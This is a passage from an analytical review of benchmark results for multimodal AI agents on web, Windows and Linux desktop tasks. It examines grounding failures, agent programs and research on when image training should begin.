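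Vision mattered on these sites, unlike on the phones. According to human judges, the GPT-4V agent completed 59.1 percent of the tasks, while an agent that used GPT-4 with only the accessibility tree completed 40.1 percent. The text-only agent completed only 2.3 percent of the tasks on Booking, where calendars become long, confusing text in the accessibility tree.

But as on VisualWebArena, better image reading would have prevented only some of the remaining failures. He and colleagues labelled the agent's failures on a sample of 300 tasks. In 44.4 percent of the failures, the agent got stuck, for example by scrolling in the wrong place or browsing irrelevant search results until it ran out of steps. Visual grounding errors, such as confusing a date on a calendar with an element's number, accounted for 24.8 percent. In another 21.8 percent, the agent gave a plausible but wrong answer or made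 a mistake without detecting it, and in 9.0 percent it didn't follow its instructions.

Live sites can also change between tests of different models. Sun, Fang and Chen (2025) tried to avoid this with WebArXiv, a benchmark of 275 questions about the preprint server arXiv whose answers should stay the same. An agent might have to find the second author of a paper, or open the full text to find the author's university. The models received screenshots and instructions. Sun and colleagues ran every task three times and averaged the results.

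GPT-4o again did not improve on its predecessor. In the original version of the paper, from July 2025, GPT-4o scored 32.7 percent and GPT-4 Turbo 36.4 percent, with no separate score for GPT-4V. The 3.7-point difference could easily be due to chance, and it is smaller than the effect of one setting in the agent program. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 36.4 to 43.6 percent when it could look back at only its last step instead of its last three.

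Sun and colleagues also tried a method called dynamic reflection, in which the model picks the most useful of its last three views and then chooses an action. They report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 40.2 percent overall with this method and GPT-4o scored 38.4 percent. But GPT-4o's total doesn't match its scores in the five categories. Each category has 55 tasks, so the total should equal the average of the category scores, which is 49.8 percent. Depending on which figures are right, GPT-4o was either slightly behind GPT-4 Turbo or well ahead of it.

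Google's models didn't improve steadily either. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 42.9 percent, Gemini 2.0 scored 30.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 scored 51.1 percent. Sun and colleagues don't specify which Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models they used. Google offers each generation in several sizes, so the drop may come from comparing a large model with a small one.

### Windows: GPT-4o usually behind

The worst results for GPT-4o come from Microsoft's Windows Agent Arena benchmark. Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Windows AgentArena*, wrote 154 tasks for a real copy of Windows 11, such as saving a web page to the desktop as a PDF or setting the line spacing in a document. They adapted about two thirds of them from OSWorld, on which GPT-4o also brought no gain. A script checks the final files or settings. People completed 74.5 percent of the tasks without help.

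The agent program, Navi, has to find the buttons, icons and text on the screen before it can number them. Bonatti and colleagues tried three ways of detecting them: freely available tools, Microsoft's own models, and OmniParser, another Microsoft model that also writes a short caption for each icon. They ran each method with and without the Windows accessibility tree. Navi then sent the model the marked screenshot, the previous screenshot and a history of its actions, and the model returned a line of code for the next action.

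Bonatti and colleagues' results include six like-for-like comparisons between GPT-4o and a model they label GPT-4V-1106, which matches the preview of 6 November 2023. GPT-4o scored lower in five of them. In four of those five, the gap was between 2.0 and 3.4 points, or about three to five tasks, which is too small to mean much by itself. The six results also aren't independent, because they all come from the same tasks and the same two models.

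The exception was the best set-up, OmniParser with the accessibility tree, in which GPT-4V scored 19.5 percent and GPT-4o 8.6 percent. This gap has a *z*-score of about 2.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though it is the largest of six gaps. Adding the tree to OmniParser raised GPT-4V's score by seven points and slightly lowered GPT-4o's. GPT-4V completed 27.3 percent of the coding tasks in this set-up, and GPT-4o completed none. Neither model completed any of the office tasks, while people completed 75.8 percent of them.

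GPT-4o probably scored only half as well as GPT-4V here because this combination of marks and prompt suited GPT-4V better. A weaker understanding of Windows is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-4o was slightly ahead when Navi used Microsoft's own detection models with the tree. Like Zheng and colleagues, Bonatti and colleagues often saw agents describe the right element and then pick the wrong number, such as the number of the yellow paint when the plan was to use red. A model's score in this kind of test depends heavily on how well it matches its own words to a crowded set of labels, and that can differ between models of similar general ability.

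Bonatti and colleagues also report that Navi with GPT-4o got 45.2 percent of the steps right on a benchmark of saved web pages, compared with 38.3 percent for GPT-4V. But the GPT-4V figure comes from a different agent program, by Zheng and colleagues, so the difference could be due to the program instead of the model.

### All the like-for-like pairs

The table compares older and newer models as agents on the same tasks, with the same program and input. For OpenAI, the older model is GPT-4V where it has a score and GPT-4 Turbo otherwise.

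| Test | Models | Success rate (%) | Change (points) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualAgentBench, average | GPT-4V → GPT-4o | 31.7 → 36.2 | +4.5 | 746 |
| – household | GPT-4V → GPT-4o | 36.5 → 41.4 | +4.9 | 181 |
| – Minecraft | GPT-4V → GPT-4o | 47.4 → 55.2 | +7.8 | 116 |
| – Android | GPT-4V → GPT-4o | 26.9 → 31.9 | +5.0 | 119 |
| – websites | GPT-4V → GPT-4o | 18.8 → 18.2 | −0.6 | 165 |
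| – style repair | GPT-4V → GPT-4o | 29.1 → 34.5 | +5.4 | 165 |
| – style repair without the hint | GPT-4V → GPT-4o | 2.4 → 24.2 | +21.8 | 165 |
| VisualAgentBench, average | Gemini 1.0 Pro → 1.5 Pro | 6.3 → 19.8 | +13.5 | 746 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-4V as judge | GPT-4V → GPT-4o | 57.1 → 55.5 | −1.6 | 643 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o as judge | GPT-4V → GPT-4o | 63.0 → 64.1 | +1.1 | 643 |
| WebVoyager, Claude 3 Opus as judge | GPT-4V → GPT-4o | 55.1 → 54.9 | −0.2 | 643 |
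| WebArXiv | GPT-4 Turbo → GPT-4o | 36.4 → 32.7 | −3.7 | 275 |
| WebArXiv, dynamic reflection | GPT-4 Turbo → GPT-4o | 40.2 → 38.4 (or 49.8) | −1.8 (or +9.6) | 275 |
| WebArXiv | Gemini 1.5 Pro → 2.0 | 42.9 → 30.6 | −12.3 | 275 |
| WebArXiv | Gemini 1.5 Pro → 2.5 | 42.9 → 51.1 | +8.2 | 275 |
| WebArXiv, dynamic reflection | Gemini 1.5 Pro → 2.5 | 50.9 → 60.0 | +9.1 | 275 |
| Windows Agent Arena, free tools | GPT-4V → GPT-4o | 8.6 → 5.2 | −3.4 | 154 |
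| Windows Agent Arena, free tools and tree | GPT-4V → GPT-4o | 13.1 → 9.8 | −3.3 | 154 |
| Windows Agent Arena, Microsoft's models | GPT-4V → GPT-4o | 11.3 → 9.3 | −2.0 | 154 |
| Windows Agent Arena, Microsoft's models and tree | GPT-4V → GPT-4o | 13.1 → 13.3 | +0.2 | 154 |
| Windows Agent Arena, OmniParser | GPT-4V → GPT-4o | 12.5 → 9.4 | −3.1 | 154 |
| Windows Agent Arena, OmniParser and tree | GPT-4V → GPT-4o | 19.5 → 8.6 | −10.9 | 154 |

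## OSWorld in 2024: no gain from GPT-4V to GPT-4o

GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4V on OSWorld. Xie and colleagues tested both models with three ways of representing the screen. With a plain screenshot, GPT-4V scored 5.26 percent and GPT-4o scored 5.03 percent. With a screenshot and accessibility tree, the scores were 12.17 and 11.21 percent. Chance could easily explain both differences. With set-of-marks, GPT-4V scored 11.77 percent and GPT-4o only 4.59 percent, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The best agent, at 12.24 percent, was a version of GPT-4 that received no image. Poor grounding held the scores down, because the models often identified the right target but clicked in the wrong place.

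### A working desktop

OSWorld's 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, inside a virtual machine that the researchers can reset after every task. A script first downloads files and opens programs, so the agent often starts in the middle of somebody's work. One task is to make Bing the default search engine, and another is to erase all the highlighting in a document. In 101 tasks, the agent has to use several programs, for instance to save the charts from an emailed document to Google Drive.

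Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours preparing the benchmark. They took many of the tasks from forums, tutorials and how-to videos, and adapted 84 from older benchmarks. Because each program stores its results differently, they wrote 134 checking functions, compared with six for VisualWebArena. Some compare a finished spreadsheet with a reference copy, and another decrypts the account details in Thunderbird, an email program.

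Computer science students who had not used the programs before completed 72.36 percent of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. On a sample of 100 tasks from WebArena, the median time was 35 seconds and the success rate was about 88 percent.

The agent controls the mouse and keyboard by writing short pieces of Python code. It sees the current screen and its three most recent observations and actions. It has 15 steps to complete a task, and the prompt includes an instruction not to declare a task impossible too easily.

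### Scores near the floor

The table gives success rates in percent for each way of showing the screen. The *z*-scores come from the same simple test used for VisualWebArena, and only values beyond about ±2 are hard to explain by chance. For the tree alone, the older models are the text-only GPT-4 and Gemini Pro.

| Input | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | *z* | Gemini Pro Vision | Gemini 1.5 Pro | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
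| Accessibility tree | 12.24 (GPT-4) | 11.36 | −0.4 | 2.37 (Gemini Pro) | 4.81 | 1.8 |
| Screenshot | 5.26 | 5.03 | −0.1 | 5.80 | 5.40 | −0.2 |
| Screenshot and tree | 12.17 | 11.21 | −0.4 | 3.48 | 5.10 | 1.1 |
| Set-of-marks | 11.77 | 4.59 | −3.6 | 1.06 | 7.79 | 4.5 |

Most of these scores are too low to reveal a modest improvement. GPT-4V completed about 19 tasks from plain screenshots, and GPT-4o would have had to complete about 33 (9 percent) for the gain to be statistically significant. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o completed about a fifth more tasks than GPT-4V. The same relative gain on OSWorld would have been only four tasks.

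An agent that declared every task impossible would score 8.1 percent, because 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible. No Google model reached that score, and neither did any agent that worked from plain screenshots. Declaring tasks impossible probably helped Gemini Pro Vision, which had the highest plain-screenshot score. About eight of its 21 successes were in GIMP and the code editor VS Code, which account for only 49 of all the tasks but half of the impossible ones. Xie and colleagues noticed that the model tended to declare failure easily when it worked from screenshots. Its small lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro in that format is therefore weak evidence that it was the better agent.

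The accessibility tree made much more difference than the newer model did. GPT-4V's score more than doubled when the tree was added to the screenshot, a difference with a *z*-score of about 3.4. GPT-4o did no better with both inputs (11.21 percent) than with the tree alone (11.36 percent). The tree supplies coordinates that a model would otherwise have to estimate from the screenshot.

The agents also did best where they could avoid the mouse. For example, when asked to remove the subtitles from a video and save them as a separate file, GPT-4V opened a terminal and typed two commands. Spreadsheets, which require many precise clicks, were much harder. Neither GPT-4V nor GPT-4o completed any of the 47 spreadsheet tasks from plain screenshots.

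### The drop with set-of-marks

With set-of-marks, GPT-4V completed about 43 tasks and GPT-4o about 17. Even allowing for the eight comparisons in the table, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1 time in 400. GPT-4o did worse in many applications, completing nine fewer tasks in the Chrome browser, five fewer in Thunderbird and four fewer in spreadsheets. It did better only on tasks that involve the operating system itself, completing five to GPT-4V's two.

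Xie and colleagues don't explain this drop. Their discussion of set-of-marks concerns GPT-4V, which did about as well with marks as with a screenshot and tree. Besides the clutter in spreadsheets, they point to misplaced boxes and to tasks that require clicking between marked elements. In one VS Code task they describe, an agent without marks edited a settings file directly, while an agent with marks searched the settings menus for a checkbox and failed. But GPT-4V faced the same boxes and menus as GPT-4o, so these problems alone don't explain the drop.

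GPT-4o scored exactly the same with marks as with plain screenshots in six of the ten task groups, including Chrome, Thunderbird and spreadsheets. It seems to have got almost no benefit from the numbered boxes or the accompanying list of element names. One possible reason is that the prompt let a model give coordinates instead of a number if it thought it could do so precisely. If GPT-4o often did this, it would have been guessing positions just as it did with plain screenshots. This is speculation, and a fault in the test run could produce the same pattern.

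Declaring tasks impossible less often can explain only a small part of GPT-4o's drop. GPT-4V with marks correctly identified five of the 30 impossible tasks. Even if GPT-4o identified none, that would account for five of the 26 or so tasks it lost.

By contrast, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro completed about 25 more tasks with marks than the older Gemini Pro Vision, which had completed only four. With numbered elements, GPT-4o also usually trailed GPT-4V on Windows but was slightly ahead on VisualWebArena. The ability to use marks thus seems to depend on the model and the kind of screen, and a newer model isn't always better at it.

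### Right plan, wrong click

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs by GPT-4V agents and found misplaced clicks in more than 75 percent of them. The agents often described the correct steps in their code comments and then clicked on the wrong coordinates, which Xie and colleagues summarise as "strong planning but weak execution capabilities".

In one simple example, GPT-4V had to centre a document's heading. It planned to select the heading and click the "center" button. It dragged the mouse across where it expected the heading to be, then clicked at (400, 150), aiming for the button. It clicked there again, tried (340, 80) and failed the task.

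In another task, GPT-4V had to reduce the brightness of a picture in GIMP. It found the "Colors" menu but had to guess the position of the "Brightness-Contrast" option. It assumed that the items were 28 pixels apart and opened "Shadows-Highlights" instead. It cancelled, guessed again and opened "Exposure", then "Color Balance", then "Color Temperature", and continued until it ran out of steps. Xie and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of knowledge about the software. But the agent named the right menu and option in its comments, so poor grounding seems at least as important.

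One bad click often led to others. A stray click could open an unrelated program or a pop-up, and the agents rarely got back to the task. In a shopping task, GPT-4V clicked a "favorite" button instead of a product category and never recovered.

The agents had other problems besides misplaced clicks, so fixing the clicks would not have made 75 percent of the failed runs succeed. With marks, GPT-4V completed 16.8 percent of the tasks that took people less than a minute, but only 4.6 percent of those that took more than three minutes. People also did worse on the longer tasks, but still completed about half of them. Changes to the screen also easily confused the agents. When Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V did fairly well and moved the windows, shrank them or opened irrelevant programs, its success rate fell by 60 to 80 percent.

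### When people did the clicking

The most direct way to measure how much poor grounding lowers an agent's performance is to have a person do the grounding instead. Zheng and colleagues did this in January 2024 with SeeAct, their agent program for websites, and compared human grounding with several automatic methods.

SeeAct's best automatic method turned grounding into a multiple-choice question. A small language model ranked the elements on the page and kept the top 50. SeeAct then showed GPT-4V the text and code of these elements in groups of up to 17, along with the option "none of these", and GPT-4V picked the one that matched its description.

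GPT-4V completed 37.8 percent of 90 tasks on live websites with this method, and 51.1 percent with human grounding. GPT-4 without images completed 13.3 percent, but it ran in a different agent program that couldn't close pop-ups, so the researchers closed them by hand.

Grounding mattered even more in tests of single steps on saved web pages. The table shows the share of steps that GPT-4V got right on three samples of 30 tasks each. GPT-4V had the most trouble when it had to either write an element's text and type for the program to match or pick a numbered box on the screenshot.

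| Grounding method | New tasks on familiar sites (%) | New sites (%) | New subject areas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element's text and type | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| Numbered boxes on the screenshot | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| Multiple choice in text | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| A person | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Zheng and colleagues examined 100 steps in which GPT-4V described the right action but chose the wrong numbered box. In 54 of them, the target element had no box, and GPT-4V invented a number instead of answering that there was none. In the other 46, it found the right box but gave the wrong number, often that of a neighbouring element.

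Even with human grounding, GPT-4V failed nearly half of the live tasks, so planning errors were also common. Poor grounding hurt performance more on longer tasks, where the gap between human and automatic grounding was wider.

SeeAct remained competitive for more than a year. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared it with five later agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. Only two beat it: OpenAI's Operator, which completed 61 percent of the tasks, and a version of Anthropic's Claude that could control a computer. SeeAct also improved with a newer model, scoring 30.3 percent with GPT-4.1 and 42.3 percent with GPT-5 on the same tasks in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025).

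### When another model did the clicking

Later experiments showed how much poor grounding had lowered GPT-4o's score on OSWorld. *OS-ATLAS* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model to locate elements on a screen, using more than 13 million examples from websites, phones and desktops. GPT-4o still planned each step, but the small model supplied the coordinates. GPT-4o's score rose from 5.03 percent to 14.63 percent, which was higher than any agent's score in the original tests.

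The gain also suggests that GPT-4o's poor set-of-marks result came from a problem with grounding, or locating where to click. With marks, it completed none of the 15 Thunderbird tasks and two of the 46 Chrome tasks. With coordinates from OS-Atlas, it completed four Thunderbird tasks and nine Chrome tasks, close to the five and eleven that GPT-4V completed with marks. GPT-4o could evidently plan more of these tasks than it completed with marks.

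*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) went further with a grounding model called Jedi. GPT-4o wrote a short instruction for each step, such as which button to press, and Jedi turned it into a click. With the original limit of 15 steps, the pair completed an average of 22.7 percent of OSWorld's tasks over four runs, compared with 5.0 percent for GPT-4o alone. Raising the limit to 100 steps increased the score to 27.0 percent. On Windows Agent Arena, Jedi raised GPT-4o's score from 9.4 to 30.2 percent within 15 steps.

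These experiments changed the prompts as well as the grounding, so grounding may not account for the whole gain. But Jedi located only 54.1 percent of the elements in a separate test that Xie, Deng and colleagues built from OSWorld screenshots, so better grounding could have raised GPT-4o's score further.

Poor grounding can also hide improvements in other abilities. In Gou and colleagues' comparison on the ScreenSpot test from *SeeClick* (2024), GPT-4o located 23.6 percent of desktop icons, up from GPT-4's 11.8 percent, but did about as well as GPT-4 on most other elements. Suppose a model always plans perfectly and a task requires three correct clicks with no retries. With GPT-4's overall accuracy of 16.2 percent, the model would complete about 0.4 percent of such tasks, and with GPT-4o's 18.3 percent, about 0.6 percent. With the 85.1 percent that OS-Atlas achieved on descriptions from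 GPT-4o, it would complete about 62 percent. Real agents can retry and use the keyboard, but a model that misses most of its targets is unlikely to benefit much from better planning.

Professional software was even harder. On *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025), which uses high-resolution screenshots of programs for engineering, science and design, GPT-4o located 0.8 percent of the elements and none of the icons. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 93.17 percent on the same test, according to *GroundAnything* (2026).

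## How much of the gain came from native multimodality

The published results don't show that native multimodality made agents better, and several point to other causes. On VisualWebArena, using stronger language models, adding image captions and improving the agent program each raised performance more than switching from GPT-4V to GPT-4o. Controlled studies give some support to training on images from the start, but they measured its benefits with tests such as answering questions about pictures, not with agent tasks.

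Each row of the table isolates one main change on VisualWebArena's 910 tasks. The *z*-scores come from the same simple test as before.

| What changed | Models | Tasks completed | Gain | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions added to the page's text | GPT-4 | 66 → 116 | +50 | 3.9 |
| Screenshots added to the captions | GPT-4 → GPT-4V | 116 → 137 | +21 | 1.4 |
| Set-of-marks instead of the accessibility tree | GPT-4V | 137 → 149 | +12 | 0.8 |
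| Newer OpenAI model | GPT-4V → GPT-4o | 149 → 180 | +31 | 1.9 |
| Newer Google model | Gemini 1.0 Pro → 1.5 Pro | 52 → 109 | +57 | 4.7 |
| Newer text-only model, with captions | Llama 2 70B → Llama 3 70B | 6 → 89 | +83 | 8.9 |
| Tree search | GPT-4o | 172 → 240 | +68 | 3.8 |
| Tree search | Llama 3 70B with captions | 69 → 152 | +83 | 6.0 |

### What seeing the page added

GPT-4 completed 7.25 percent of the tasks when Koh and colleagues gave it only the accessibility tree. It reached 12.75 percent when a small captioning model, BLIP-2, added a description of every picture. GPT-4V, which received the same tree and captions plus a screenshot, scored 15.05 percent, and set-of-marks raised this to 16.37 percent. Together, these steps added 83 completed tasks, nearly three times as many as GPT-4o added later.

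But 50 of the 83 came from captions alone, without the model seeing any images. On many tasks a rough description was enough. For example, one task was to open the comments on a post with a picture of a keyboard. Without captions, GPT-4 guessed and opened the most popular post in a forum about mechanical keyboards, but the picture there didn't show a keyboard. With captions, it succeeded.

Screenshots helped most where captions left out details needed for the task. On tasks that require reading text in an image, the success rate rose from 6.4 percent with captions to 12.2 percent with screenshots. On the tasks with the hardest images, GPT-4 scored 4.8 percent with text alone and 8.0 percent with captions, while GPT-4V with set-of-marks scored 12.4 percent.

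All of these runs used OpenAI previews from November 2023, so the gains came before the models that people usually call natively multimodal. The switch from captions to screenshots also changed the model, from GPT-4 Turbo to its vision version. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the two differ, so the 21 extra tasks may not be due to the screenshots alone.

### A native model that did badly and a text model that did well

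Native multimodal training is not enough to make a model a good agent, and Gemini 1.0 Pro is the simplest example. Google trained it on several kinds of data from the beginning, but it completed only 52 tasks with set-of-marks, about a third of GPT-4V's total.

Gemini 1.0 Pro's weakness had little to do with images. Given only text, it completed 20 tasks, the same number as OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 completed 66.

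Gemini seemed to make good use of screenshots. Adding them to the captions raised the number of tasks it completed from 35 to 55, an increase of more than half, compared with less than a fifth for OpenAI's models. We would expect this if joint training helped a model use images, but the numbers are so small that the difference between the two increases could easily be chance. Unlike GPT-4V, Gemini did better on tasks that required reading text in images than on the rest, but it did worse on tasks that included a picture in the instruction. Koh and colleagues suggest that it may have had trouble with images interleaved with text.

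Google's later progress is also hard to credit to native multimodal training. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 57 more tasks than Gemini 1.0 Pro, but Google says the whole Gemini family was multimodal from the start. The gain must have come from something else, such as the model's design, size or training data.

The Gemini result shows that native training isn't sufficient, but not that it was useless, since a Gemini trained on text first might have done even worse. GPT-4V also isn't a clear example of text-first training, because OpenAI's description of its training fits both approaches.

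Meta's Llama models improved on this benchmark without any training on images. Given text and captions, Llama 2 70B completed 6 tasks and Llama 3 70B completed 89 (9.78 percent), 34 more than Gemini 1.0 Pro completed with screenshots.

Captions did not help Llama 2, which completed 10 tasks without them. GPT-3.5 completed only 7 more tasks with them, and GPT-4 completed 50 more. A model apparently has to be fairly good at planning and choosing valid actions before extra information about the page helps it. VisualWebArena therefore measures general ability as well as vision, even though every task requires some visual information.

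GPT-4o's gain may have had a different cause from Llama's. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on text and beat it on vision, and GPT-4o was far better at repairing web pages by comparing two pictures. Better vision is a plausible reason for some of its 31 extra tasks. But OpenAI could have improved vision with more images, better images or a longer final stage of training, and we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from any such changes and how much from joint training.

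### The same model in a better agent program

An ordinary agent commits to one action at a time and has to find its own way back from mistakes. The tree search program by Koh and colleagues lets GPT-4o try out several actions on the website and return to the most promising page. Each search has five steps:

1. The program takes the most promising unexamined page from a queue. At the start, this is the current page.
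2. GPT-4o judges the page from the task, the screenshots so far, the earlier actions and the page's address. An answer of "success" earns 1 point, "not yet, but on the right track" earns 0.5 and "failure" earns 0. The program collects 20 answers and averages them. With 4 successes, 10 answers of "on the right track" and 6 failures, the page would score (4 + 10 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.45.
3. If this is the highest score so far, the program records the page as the best one. It ends the search and goes to the best page once a score reaches a set threshold or it has examined 20 pages.
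4. Otherwise, unless the page is already at the maximum depth of five, the program samples 20 suggestions for the next action from GPT-4o and keeps the five most common.
5. The program carries out each of these actions and adds the resulting pages to the queue. Each new page takes its place in the queue from the score of the page before it. The program then returns to step 1.

The program returns to an earlier page by resetting the website and replaying the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

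In one task, the agent had to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, GPT-4o added the first, went back to the home page and failed to find the second. With search, it abandoned unsuccessful paths, typed in a new query and found the second product.

With the same limit of five actions, search raised GPT-4o's score from 18.9 to 26.4 percent. That is 68 more tasks completed, more than twice the gain from GPT-4V to GPT-4o. The relative improvement was largest on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, where the success rate rose from 12.7 to 22.2 percent.

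A test on 200 tasks suggests that GPT-4o considered the right actions in many of the tasks it failed without search, but didn't choose them. It completed 24.5 percent of the tasks without search and 37.0 percent with search, when it judged each page itself. When the benchmark's own check judged the pages instead, the score rose to 43.5 percent.

The success rate doesn't reflect the extra requirements of search, which can take up to 20 times as many calls to the model and relies on a website that the program can reset. On a real shopping site, an agent couldn't place an order just to see what happened. Search more than doubled Llama 3's score, to 16.7 percent, but GPT-4o judged the pages from screenshots, so this agent was no longer text-only.

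On the desktop, a new agent program helped GPT-4o even more. *Agent S* (Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2024) raised its OSWorld score from 11.21 to 20.58 percent, a gain of about 35 tasks (*z* = 3.5). Both the baseline agent and the new one received a screenshot and the accessibility tree. Replacing GPT-4V with GPT-4o had brought no gain on OSWorld.

Agent S divides the work among several roles, all played by the same model. A "manager" turns the task into a how-to question, searches the web for instructions and looks up summaries of similar tasks the agent has tried. It then splits the task into subtasks. A "worker" carries out the subtasks, using notes on earlier successes. Another part of the program watches for repeated actions and suggests alternatives. If the worker gets stuck, the manager makes a new plan.

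The program also makes grounding easier. It numbers the elements in the accessibility tree and adds any text that it finds in the screenshot but not in the tree. GPT-4o selects an element by number instead of guessing its coordinates, and it takes only one action before it sees the screen again.

Agashe and colleagues removed parts of the program to measure how much each contributed, using 65 of the tasks. The full version completed 26.15 percent, compared with 10.77 percent for the original OSWorld agent. The score fell to 16.80 percent without web search, and to 13.85 percent without web search or either kind of memory. One task is worth about 1.5 points, so the exact ranking of the parts is uncertain, but much of the gain seems to have come from looking up how to use the software.

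Some of the gain may also have come from practice. Before the test, the agent filled its memory by attempting tasks that a model had made up. Some of these began from the same screens as OSWorld's own tasks, though the tasks themselves were different. The original agent had no such preparation. On Windows Agent Arena, GPT-4o scored 18.2 percent with Agent S and 13.3 percent with Navi in a similar set-up. The difference is about eight tasks out of 154, which could be chance.

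ICAL, another agent program tested on VisualWebArena, learns from demonstrations and human feedback. It reached 23.4 percent before researchers applied tree search to the benchmark. *ExACT* (2024) describes a later agent that uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo, and can judge pages by having several copies of a model debate them. The 52.9 percent that Hwang and colleagues list for a GPT-5 agent also doesn't isolate the effect of native training, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4V in far more than how it learned to read images.

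### The case for training on images from the start

Google argued for native training on the grounds that models made of separate parts struggle with complex reasoning about what they see. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Han, Tong et al., 2026) gives a more specific reason. It argues that a language model that learns about images late has to fit them into representations it has already built for text, which limits what it can take from an image. Early training, it argues, lets the representations of text and images develop together.

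*More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a typical recent version of native training, in which the program cuts each picture into small patches, converts them into embeddings and places the embeddings between the words of a document. Researchers can study this approach by training many small models that differ in only one respect, which nobody can do with GPT-4V and GPT-4o.

The largest such study gives only modest support for native training. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models, most with between 0.3 and 4 billion parameters. They mainly compared designs with and without a separate image encoder. Both learned from text and images from the start, so the comparison shows the effect of the encoder, not of when training on images begins.

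The main measure was the loss, which is lower when a model predicts unfamiliar text better. With or without an encoder, the loss fell roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.049), where *C* is the amount of computation used in training, so doubling the computation cut the loss by about 3 percent. After further training to answer questions, the models without an encoder averaged 47.6 percent on five tests about pictures, and those with one averaged 46.8 percent.

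A smaller experiment in the same study addresses timing more directly. Shukor and colleagues compared a model that learned from text and images from scratch with one that started from an existing language model, already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. The native model started behind and caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but it might need up to a trillion to catch up on text and mixed documents. Native training may therefore require less training overall, counting that of the original language model, but it didn't produce a clearly better model.

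More recent studies have varied when images enter training. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares three schedules with the same totals of text and image tokens. Images made up 10 percent of the data throughout training, 20 percent in the second half only, or 50 percent in the last fifth only.

| Test | Images from the start | From halfway | In the last fifth |
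|---|---|---|---|
| Visual knowledge | 25.8 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Visual reasoning | 43.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 |
| Reading text in images | 65.7 | 64.1 | 61.5 |
| Text knowledge | 45.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| Text reasoning | 58.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| Code | 24.8 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

This is the most direct support for Google's argument. Starting early improved visual reasoning the most, by 4.8 points, and did not hurt performance on text or code. Reading text in images more accurately could also help an agent, since GPT-4V was weak at this on VisualWebArena.

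Han and colleagues, at Meta, also found that early joint training worked better than adding images later. They describe "vision laziness", in which a model trained on images late learns less from them and relies too much on what it knows from text. An agent with this problem might click where a button usually is instead of where it is on the screen, though the researchers didn't test this. They also found that vision depends on language. Adding more text while keeping the amount of image data constant steadily improved the models' answers about pictures.

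*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026), a study by the Japanese company Noetra, found a trade-off in when to introduce images during training. The models all used a ready-made image encoder and trained on the same 56 billion tokens, differing only in when the images began. Introducing images early preserved the models' ability with text, while introducing them late made the models better at predicting captions. A model with 1 billion parameters had a caption loss of 0.97 with images from the start and 0.87 with images only at the end.

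But the lower caption loss didn't lead to consistently better answers about pictures. When images were introduced latest in training rather than earliest, scores were higher on GQA, a test of questions about photographs (42.1 percent against 41.3), but lower on another test, MME (68.4 percent against 70.6). Late training's advantage on captions also shrank as models grew, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large would have about half the advantage. Liew and colleagues recommend early training, mainly because it protects language ability without clearly harming vision.

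Joint training may even improve some abilities that involve no images. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 250 billion tokens of text, with or without 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text. Average scores on 16 text tests stayed about the same, but the models that had seen images did better on text-only questions about mazes and maps, and their lead grew with model size. Because the other models never saw images, the comparison doesn't show whether learning from images early is better than learning from them late.

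None of these comparisons tested agents. They measured loss, answers to questions, captions and, in Meta's case, the quality of generated images. The images were also much less detailed than a computer screen, at 224 by 224 pixels in the studies by Shukor and colleagues and Han and colleagues. Shrinking an OSWorld screenshot to that size would reduce a toolbar icon from 24 pixels wide to less than 3. The studies can't show whether early training helps a model find and click such an icon, which was the main difficulty for agents on OSWorld.

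### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A direct test would train two models of the same size and design on the same text and images, using the same amount of compute. One would train on images from the start of pretraining and the other only near the end. Both would then get the same further training, including practice at using computers. Repeating the test with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

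Both models would then attempt the same tasks in the same agent program, once with only text and once with screenshots. If *J* is the success rate of the jointly trained model and *L* that of the model trained late, the benefit specific to vision is

(*J*<sub>screen</sub> − *J*<sub>text</sub>) − (*L*<sub>screen</sub> − *L*<sub>text</sub>).

This subtracts any advantage that one model has even without images. The difference between *J*<sub>text</sub> and *L*<sub>text</sub> would be interesting in itself, because joint training may affect planning as well as vision. Running the screenshot test with and without numbered boxes would show whether any benefit came from better grounding.

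Suppose joint training raised the screenshot success rate from 16.4 to 19.8 percent, the same gain GPT-4o showed. The test would need about 2,000 independent tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference if researchers didn't match the two models' results task by task. Matching them would reduce the number to about 1,000 if the correlation between the results was 0.5. Measuring the benefit specific to vision would take more tasks, because that estimate combines four success rates instead of two.

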